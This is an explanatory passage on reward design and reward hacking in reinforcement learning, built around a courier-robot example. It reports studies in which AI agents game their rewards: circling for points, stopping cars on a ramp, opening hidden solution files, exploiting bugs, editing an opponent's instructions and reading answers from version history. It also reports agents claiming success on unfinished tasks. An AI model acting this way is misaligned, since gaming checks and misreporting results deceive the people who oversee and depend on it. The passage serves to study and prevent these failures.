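Some steps that slow a delivery are worth the time. The courier may check the label, slow down at a kerb to protect the parcel, or wait for the customer to confirm the address. Suppose a check adds 5 steps to the 35-step route and prevents a delivery to the wrong door on 4% of trips, and ignore all other failures. If any handover counts as a success, the check only lowers the return under the maze reward, from 0.685 to 0.64. If wrong deliveries earn nothing, skipping the check still returns more on average, $0.96 \times 0.685 = 0.658$,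 so the courier skips it. With a coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.9, checking returns 0.88 and skipping returns 0.859, which makes the check worthwhile.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of error in a stand-in reward. *Misweighting* gets the relative importance of two goals wrong. An *ontological* error measures a different quantity, for example by rewarding fewer turns when the aim is a shorter wait. A *scope* error measures only part of what matters. For example, if the clock ran only while the courier was driving, the courier could reduce its measured time by stopping at the kerb and making the customer come out.

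### Goodhart's law among fast and slow attempts

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, is that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. For the courier, the regularity is the link between speed and success. The table gives an invented record of 1,000 ordinary trips.

| What the courier does | Trips | Steps per trip | Parcels that arrive intact |
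|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the parcel over the gate | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Finds the address directly | 690 | 30 | 660 |
| Gets lost first | 300 | 70 | 210 |

Overall, 87% of the parcels arrive intact, and speed has a correlation of 0.32 with success. Among the fastest 700 trips, 95% of the parcels arrive intact, but among the fastest ten, only 20% do. Mild selection for speed therefore improves the results, but strong selection makes them much worse. Training also selects, because it makes the behaviour behind high-reward attempts more common. If the scoring program gives broken and intact parcels the same score, the courier gets the highest reward by throwing every parcel over the gate.

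Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. They argue that designers usually picture ordinary behaviour when they write a reward. The definition doesn't limit how much the two rewards differ in situations that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches, and an agent in training may well reach them.

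Whether a trained policy counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy it is compared with. Suppose an untrained courier delivers 20% of its parcels, and training on the maze reward raises this to 85% by the short route, although a route with 98% success was available. This isn't reward hacking relative to the untrained courier, but it is relative to a human courier who already delivers 98%, at least if the owner cares only about deliveries.

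### When two rewards disagree

An earlier definition doesn't need a base policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected returns under two rewards. The rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

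$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose the courier's proxy reward is the maze reward and its true reward is the share of parcels delivered. Switching from the long route to the short one raises the expected proxy return from 0.671 to 0.697 but lowers deliveries from 98% to 85%, so the two rewards are hackable. With a coefficient of 0.7, the long route scores higher on both rewards, so they are unhackable on these two policies.

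Two examples fit the definition. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

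Unhackable rewards are rare once the agent can randomise. Skalse and colleagues consider all stationary stochastic policies, which are all the rules that assign probabilities to actions on the basis of the current state. They prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable on this set only if

- at least one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected return, or
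- the two rank all policies identically.

The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception. The second covers changes that preserve the ranking, such as doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping. A time incentive that affects the agent's choices meets this second exception only if it trades time against success exactly as the designer would.

The courier example shows why randomising makes such a difference. The coefficient is still 0.7, but the courier can now also stay at the depot, which earns nothing. If it takes the long route on 90% of days and stays at the depot on the rest, its expected return is 0.666 and it delivers 88% of its parcels. If it always takes the short route, its expected return is 0.731 and it delivers 85%. Switching from the mixture to the short route raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, even though the long route is the best option under both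 rewards.

Hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking, though. The best policy in this example is still to take the long route every day, and the bound on lost success still applies to the best policy under any time incentive. Skalse and colleagues' definition, which they call "arguably too strict," counts every reversal, however small, even if training would never lead from one policy to the other.

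They also prove a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every reward can be paired with a non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to it. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. In this example, the designer can safely leave things out only if together they matter no more than the least important thing the reward includes. By analogy, a step count is risky to reward, because the smallest difference it registers is a single step, and a damaged parcel usually matters more than that.

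### More capable agents and a car that never merged

In 2022, Pan and colleagues published some of the first systematic evidence on what happens as agents get better at optimising a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained agents of differing ability on each flawed reward, mainly by varying the size of the neural network, and scored them on the true reward. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

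One example shows how rewarding speed can lengthen journeys. Cars had to merge from a ramp onto a highway, and the designer wanted to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded average speed instead. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which can earn a higher reward. Suppose that merging would slow all eleven cars to 25 metres per second. If one car stops and the other ten drive at 30, the average speed rises to 27.3, even though the passengers in the stopped car make no progress.

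Most of the proxies that Pan and colleagues tested correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, but hacking still occurred. Only the merging task had a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues later also studied average speed in a traffic simulator and found a clear positive correlation with shorter commutes. They measured the correlation on cars that followed a model of human driving, while Pan and colleagues measured it on agents in training. The choice of drivers probably explains at least part of the difference between the two results.

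The researchers chose both the proxies and the true rewards, so five cases out of nine isn't an estimate of how often rewards fail in general. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. A designer who cared mainly about health would have reversed them. Larger networks weren't always worse. When agents in Riverraid were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and scored more points, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

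### Why a proxy first helps and then hurts

Pan and colleagues also trained one agent for increasingly long periods on a flawed version of the Riverraid reward. The true reward rose at first and then fell. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a geometric explanation for this pattern.

Suppose the courier spends 10 steps of each trip wandering and 20 steps checking the address and handling the parcel gently. Each step of wandering lowers the trip's value to its owner by 1, and each step of care raises it by 0.6, after allowing for the time it takes. The reward subtracts 1 for either kind of step, so an algorithm that follows the steepest increase in reward cuts both at the same rate. The trip's value starts at $20 \times 0.6 - 10 = 2$ and rises to 6 when the wandering is gone and 10 steps of care remain. After that, the courier can save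 steps only by taking less care, and the value falls to 0.

In the general version, Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Training first moves straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, which may lower the true reward. The courier reaches a side when it has no wandering left to cut.

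They measure the difference between two rewards as an angle, after removing any part that doesn't affect how policies rank. At an angle of 0, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$, training should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{length of the proxy reward vector}).$$

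The distance is the change in the visit frequencies, and the length of the proxy reward vector is the fastest possible gain.

In the courier example, the angle is about 76 degrees, so the threshold is 97% of the fastest possible gain. Once the wandering is gone, the gain per unit of distance drops to 71% of the maximum, so the rule stops training when the value to the owner is at its peak of 6. If the designer knew the angle was below 45 degrees, the rule would let training continue, which would be right because the owner would then also want less checking.

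Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards. Optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could start to fall, even if the true reward is still rising. The designer also has to know a bound on the angle, and if the bound is too small, the protection can fail completely.

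### Keeping close to ordinary behaviour

Later researchers looked for ways to keep training on a proxy without lowering the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward that grows as the agent's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. The weaker the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, the stronger the penalty has to be. In tests on traffic, pandemic control, insulin dosing and a language model trained on human feedback, the method prevented reward hacking and improved on the base policy.

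Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst true reward that would have the assumed correlation $r$ with the proxy. In five environments, their agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They also derive a guarantee. If the new policy's average proxy reward is $m$ standard deviations above that of the base policy, its true reward improves by at least

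$$r\,m - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

standard deviations. Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy. It is 0 when they are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on situations that used to be rare.

The same inequality applies to the record of 1,000 trips. Keeping a share $q$ of them gives $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$, which is 0.43 for the fastest 700 and 99 for the fastest ten. For the fastest 700, the inequality guarantees a rise in the success rate of at least 5.3 percentage points, and the actual rise is 7.4. For the fastest ten, the lower limit is so far below zero that it guarantees nothing. A correlation of 0.32 therefore justifies mild pressure for speed but not strong pressure.

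To use the guarantee, the designer has to know the correlation, which requires scoring some ordinary attempts on the true outcome. The guarantee also excludes any policy that does things the base policy never does. For example, if no courier in the record ever threw a parcel, the data would give no information about what happens when one does.

The true reward can also rise and then fall when language models are trained on a proxy. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt. The proxy reward reached almost 0.9 within about 50 training steps. On problems without the loophole, the true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to 0 after two.

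Deng and colleagues then restricted the updates to directions found during brief training on clean data, and the true reward was still above 0.5 after two passes. Their study shows that a proxy reward can stay very high after the model has lost its real ability on the task. It doesn't show how quickly an ordinary reward would fail, because it is a preliminary study of one small model and the loophole was there for the model to find.

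### The case for rewarding something else

None of this means that the best reward to train on is always the true objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto made the opposing case in 2009. They separate the designer's measure of success from the reward the agent receives, and define the *optimal reward* as the one that leads a given agent to the best results on the designer's measure:

$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{true outcome of the agent trained on } R\,].$$

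An agent with unlimited learning ability could do no better than to maximise the true outcome directly, but a limited agent may need a different reward. In one example, a simulated animal's success depended only on how long it avoided hunger, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The best reward for it was also higher when it wasn't thirsty, because this helped it learn to drink in time to eat. The step penalty similarly sped up learning in the corridor, and the temporary distance reward for the navigating robots had the same purpose.

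A short planning horizon can also help a learner with limited data. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards matter over roughly the next 100 steps, and with 0.9 over roughly the next ten. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in 2015 that such a learner can do better on a long-term objective by planning with a smaller discount factor than the objective uses. With a longer horizon, more policies can look best only because of errors in the learner's estimates. Shortening the horizon works like *regularisation* in statistics, which limits how closely a model can fit noisy data.

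Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward dropped slightly less for agents with smaller discount factors. On their fitted line, the average drop rises from 0.3% of the possible range of returns at a discount factor near 0 to 1.0% at a factor near 1, and the discount factor explains very little of the variation between cases. Because they used the same discount factor to train the agents and to measure the true return, they didn't test whether a short horizon helps when the designer cares about the long term.

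Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises that a reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game. By the same reasoning, a courier agent should earn its reward for parcels that arrive intact and on time, and should work out for itself when to drive fast and when to check an address.

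The choice between these positions depends on whether someone judges the altered reward by the true outcome. Singh, Lewis and Barto's definition includes this test, so a reward that made the animal hungrier would lose the comparison. If nobody measures how many parcels arrive intact, nothing protects the designer from a bad reward, and Sutton and Barto's advice is much safer. For the courier, the true outcome has to include both parcels and time, traded off at the rate its owner would accept.

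When a reward passes the test, the result applies only to the agent that was tested. Average speed was an adequate reward for Pan and colleagues' smaller networks but a bad one for their larger networks. Testing many rewards and picking the one with the best score also tends to overstate how well it works. Suppose a designer trains 20 couriers on different rewards, all of them truly deliver 95% of their parcels, and the designer tests each on 100 trips. The best of them will appear to deliver about 98.6%, so the designer needs to test it on new trips to measure it fairly.

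### Reward hacking in 2026

Wang and colleagues' April 2026 survey of reward hacking proposes a general explanation, the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*. Training compresses many human goals into one number, so very different attempts can get the same score. Strong optimisation then finds the attempts that score well for the wrong reasons, and repeated training of the model and its evaluator can entrench blind spots they share. Step counts compress a great deal, since a careful 20-step attempt and a careless one get the same count.

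The survey orders the resulting behaviour by what the model exploits. In the mildest kind, the model exaggerates surface features such as length or politeness. Merging paragraphs to lower a step count would probably belong here. In more serious kinds, the model invents reasoning to support an answer, exploits a judge's weaknesses, or alters the tests or tools that produce the score. The survey also cites evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can later deceive people in other tasks. The hypothesis organises these cases well but doesn't predict how often they will occur.

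*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured cheating directly by planting opportunities for it in 21 text-based games. A model could find a file with the hidden solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, or read or edit its opponent's instructions, and a program recorded each case. The researchers tested 12 language models in runs of three games. On average, a model used a planted hack in 17.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average rate across models was 34.8% for exploiting bugs in the code and 3.8% for editing an opponent's instructions.

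These results don't simply match Pan and colleagues' finding that more capable agents hack more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won the largest share of its games without cheating, and Gemma 4 31B won the smallest, but both cheated in fewer than 10% of runs. The rates also depend heavily on what Roth and colleagues counted as cheating. Opening the solution file was enough, so a model that opened it while exploring would count as cheating. They ran each model only five times per game. The models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer systems.

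In a separate experiment with five of the models, Roth and colleagues made three of the games harder. In Wordle, for example, they allowed fewer guesses at the hidden word. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose with the difficulty. A tighter limit on steps can therefore make cheating more common even without a reward for speed, perhaps because an honest win becomes less likely. Instructions that explicitly forbade hacking lowered the rate of cheating but didn't bring it to zero.

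## Checking a time incentive before, during and after training

A designer can find many faults in a time incentive before training by writing out six short episodes, computing the return of each by hand and comparing the order of the returns with the intended ranking. The six episodes are a fast success, a slow success, a success after deliberate stalling, a fast wrong answer, an honest failure at the time limit and an immediate quit.

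### Six episodes on paper

Suppose the designer of the courier robot gives a reward of $1 - 0.9\,T/100$ for a correct delivery on step $T$. A handover at the wrong door on the same step earns half that reward, because the robot has at least learned to hand over parcels. The robot sends one command per step, and the designer adds 0.01 for each valid command to discourage malformed ones. Rewards are not discounted.

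| Episode | Last step | Original design | Without the command bonus | Repaired design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast success | 20 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Slow success | 80 | 1.08 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Stalling at the right door, then success | 100 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Fast wrong answer | 10 | 0.56 | 0.46 | −0.50 |
| Honest failure at the limit | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate quit | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

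The original design rewards slow deliveries more than fast ones. Each extra step reduces the delivery reward by 0.009 but adds 0.01 for a valid command, so the robot gains 0.001 for every step it delays. A robot that drives around until the step limit without delivering anything earns 1.00, only 0.02 less than a fast delivery.

Removing the command bonus puts the successes in the right order but exposes a fault the bonus had hidden. A handover at the wrong door on step 10 now earns more than any correct delivery after step 60.

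The repaired design gives a reward of $1 - 0.3\,T/100$ for a correct delivery, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for everything else. The intended ranking doesn't order the failures, so the designer must. Most owners would rather have an undelivered parcel returned than have to retrieve it from the wrong address. If all three failures gave a reward of 0, a robot unsure of the address would lose nothing by guessing. With the penalty, guessing on step 20 has a higher expected reward than returning the parcel only if the guess has more than about a 35% chance of being right.

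Software can do part of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes and revises rewards. One of them, CARD, keeps episodes from earlier rounds and, before training on a new reward, checks whether it ranks the successful episodes above the failed ones. These episodes include only what earlier agents did, so the designer may still have to add examples of stalling and quitting by hand.

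Short scripts can do that with little effort. In the same work, two scripts made a simulated humanoid hop backwards or rock in place. They earned about as much of the benchmark's reward for walking and crawling as the high-scoring trained policies did.

### Three changes to the episodes

A reward can pass the six-episode check and still fail when the designer changes the episodes slightly.

Under the delay test, adding an idle step to a successful episode should lower its return, and in the repaired design it does, by 0.003. The idle step should be the useless action with the highest reward, which may not be a pause. Under the original design, a pause with no command would earn nothing, while a pointless but valid command earns 0.01. For a language model, the equivalent might be a call to a tool that never reports an error.

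**One check is to merge two steps into one.** If the robot sends one command for every two blocks instead of one per block, a delivery that took 20 commands takes 10, and its return rises from 0.94 to 0.97, although the customer waits just as long. The designer should then count seconds instead of commands. If merging saves something real, such as computation, the return should rise by about the value of that saving. The designer can also try splitting a step in two, because some rewards increase with the share of steps that are useful.

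**Recompute the expected return at the agent's present success rate.** Suppose a robot early in training delivers 20% of its parcels correctly, after 50 steps on average, takes 50% to the wrong door and runs out of time with the rest. Under the repaired design, an attempt returns

$$0.2 \times 0.85 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.08,$$

while quitting returns 0. The design that passed the six-episode check would therefore teach this robot to stay at the depot. With a penalty of 0.2 for a wrong delivery, an attempt returns 0.07, so trying is worthwhile. The designer can raise the penalty to 0.5 once the robot makes fewer mistakes, and should repeat the calculation for each kind of task before doing so.

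### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied similar checks to published rewards. They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten in detail, writing to the researchers to fill in what the papers left out. For nine of the rewards, they could compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Most people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

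The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway gets a return of 501, even after a penalty for leaving the lane, while a car that stays parked gets 0.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a drive has to succeed before driving beats staying parked. One of these rewards is for crossing an intersection. It pays 1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. A successful crossing returns 0.8, a crash returns −10.1, and a car that waits for the 100-step limit gets −1. Driving is better when the success rate exceeds

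$$\frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} \approx 0.83 .$$

The reward therefore favours driving even if nearly one crossing in six ends in a crash. This is partly because of the step cost. Without it, the three returns would be 1, −10 and 0, and the reward would favour driving only if the car succeeded at least 91% of the time.

The other reward, for driving through crowds, gives no bonus for arriving, so the step cost is the only incentive to move. Driving scores higher than staying parked if the car travels more than about one kilometre per collision. This was the strictest of the nine rewards. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, it would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. They had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but the gap is too large for modest errors in those assumptions to matter.

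A heavy collision penalty can make a car that drives badly learn not to drive at all, just as the penalty for wrong deliveries kept the courier at the depot. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the final penalty according to how much risk people would accept. Training can start with a smaller penalty and raise it to that level as the car's driving improves.

They also describe a way to check odd behaviour in a trained agent. The designer takes an episode that contains the behaviour, removes the behaviour with as few edits as possible, and compares the returns of the two versions. If a courier circles the block before delivering, for example, the designer cuts out the circle. A higher return for the original episode means the reward probably encourages circling.

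To repeat these calculations, a reviewer needs the reward, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and length of a time step, but only one of the ten papers fully described all four. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that some of Knox and colleagues' checks are impractical to do by hand in domains as complex as driving, and it calls for automatic ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match a person's, but the score can mislead if the person states their preferences inaccurately.

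### How experts tune rewards

Many designers skip such calculations and adjust the reward until the trained agent behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, nearly all of them students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst returned at random. Participants chose a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a training algorithm and its settings.

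A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other incentives, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer should therefore write out the six episodes for the hardest task as well as for a typical one.

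One participant assigned a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under these rewards, the best plan is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 on nearly every step. The participant ranked the states by how good each seemed, as 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A designer who gives a small positive reward for "still working" can easily make the same mistake.

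Trial and error can also tie a reward to one training setup. Booth and colleagues retested participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. Of 22 participants whose final reward worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one algorithm. The threshold for "clearly better" was only four extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode, and each participant had several chances to reach it. But some gaps were very large. With one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, while their final choice led to 1,031.

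Changing the discount factor, itself a time incentive, had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8, then ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. The score covered all of training, so it partly measured how fast the agents learned. Even so, a designer who changes the discount factor should test the reward again.

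### What to log during training

Average reward can rise while an agent gets worse at its task. Suppose the courier gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and loses 0.01 at each step. The table compares two points in a training run.

| Logged quantity | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average steps | 70 | 10 |
| Success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Average steps in successes | 40 | 30 |
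| Average steps in failures | 100 | 1 |
| Early quits | 0% | 70% |
| Episodes stopped by the limit | 50% | 0% |

The average reward and the average number of steps both look better, but the courier now refuses most of its parcels. The drop from 40 to 30 steps in successful episodes may not be an improvement either, because the courier may now attempt only nearby addresses. The designer can check this by comparing steps on the same set of deliveries.

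For algorithms that compare attempts within a group, the designer should also log how much rewards vary within each group. *EvoTrainer*, by Chen and colleagues, tracked the share of groups in which every attempt earned nearly the same reward. In the staircase-score run that later collapsed, this share rose from 19.5% to 58.4% over the first 50 training steps, even though the average correctness score rose slightly. Rewards can also be equal because every attempt in a group succeeds, so the log should separate solved groups from failed ones.

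After an earlier run in which attempts had grown far too long, Chen and colleagues used three filters to flag bad attempts at software repairs:

- **Abandonment:** at most 3 turns and no edit to the code.
- **Idle failure:** no edit and a correctness reward of zero.
- **Overlong failure:** more than 60 turns and a correctness reward of zero.

These limits suit tasks that took the untrained model about 36 turns on average, so other tasks need their own limits. Chen and colleagues' continuous score gives partial credit, so all three filters would miss a model that idled for ten turns, because its reward wouldn't be zero. With partial credit, the filters should check whether the agent solved the task rather than whether its reward was zero.

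The success rate itself can be wrong. A larger model in the same study appeared to solve 48.8% of its tasks. An audit of its commands, prompted partly by a late jump in response length, showed that it could read the correct repairs in the projects' version history. After Chen and colleagues removed that access, its success rate was 31.0%.

### Scoring the trained agent

After training, the designer should report the success rate and the time taken separately, because the training reward mixes them. The test should use tasks that the agent hasn't seen and give results by difficulty. The best comparison is with an agent that had the same training without the time incentive. Small tests can miss a serious loss. A fall in the success rate from 90% to 85% exceeds two standard errors only with about 350 attempts for each agent, and each level of difficulty needs a sample of that size.

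The designer also has to check independently that the agent finished the task. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 language models on 47 simulated cases of an agent helping a patient get care, for example by arranging payment for a walker and ordering it. The agent has up to 150 actions and can end the case at any time with a "finish" command. A program checks the outcome and whether the agent followed the rules, such as getting the patient's consent.

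Of 1,974 runs, 1,053 left required work undone. In 744 of these, the agent declared itself finished, and in 219 it ran out of actions. Reviewers found that 717 of the agents' final reports clearly claimed success, but 233 of those came from runs that hadn't reached every required outcome. The reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify the reports, so the number of false claims is less certain than the number of incomplete runs.

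These early finishes resemble quitting under a step cost, but Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly failed to find a way through the case. When they gave two models a route known to work, the share of runs that completed the case within the rules rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Agents also didn't seem to break rules to save effort. Runs that reached every outcome averaged 80 steps if they broke a rule and 56 if they didn't. The agents could see how many actions they had left, and no experiment removed this countdown, so it may still have had some effect.

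A designer can test whether a time incentive makes an agent stop early by giving the agent a route known to work. If it still stops early, the reward is a likely cause. If it finishes, the cause may have been poor planning, but the test doesn't settle the question, because a working plan also raises the chance of success and can make an attempt worth more than quitting. Retraining without the time incentive is a more direct test, but it takes more compute.

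Difficulty mattered in *BABA-Bench* too. Among runs that reached every outcome, 11% broke a rule on the easiest cases and 45% on the hardest.

Someone should also watch a sample of successful episodes and measure anything that video doesn't show. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the two human raters found all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's arm also scored well, although at one point it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A viewer could easily miss that without a force reading.

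### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes get longer, or more episodes reach the limit | The agent earns reward for each step | Insert a useless step and see whether the return rises | Remove the bonus, or pay only for new progress |
| Average reward rises while more episodes end almost at once | Quitting returns more than trying | Compare the two at the agent's present success rate | Apply the time incentive only to successes, and give no credit for untouched work |
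| Successes get faster but less frequent | The time incentive is too strong | Compare the returns of a fast, risky policy and a slow, reliable one | Weaken the incentive, or require a minimum success rate |
| The step count falls but seconds or tokens don't | The agent packs more into each step | Merge two steps and see whether the return rises | Count the cost that matters |
| Success falls only on hard tasks | Easy and hard tasks have the same time scale | Compute the expected return for each level of difficulty | Set a time budget for each kind of task |
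| Success holds in training but falls on new tasks | The agent has learned a shortcut | Test saved versions on unseen tasks, with and without the time incentive | Use an earlier version, or retrain with a weaker incentive |
| The agent reports success on unfinished work | The agent can't find a way to finish, or the reward favours stopping | Give it a working plan, then retrain without the time incentive | Improve planning, or pay only for outcomes that a separate program has checked |
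| Nearly all attempts in a group earn the same reward | The attempts all succeed, or the agent has stopped trying | Separate solved groups from failed ones | If the agent has stopped trying, return to an earlier version and correct the reward |
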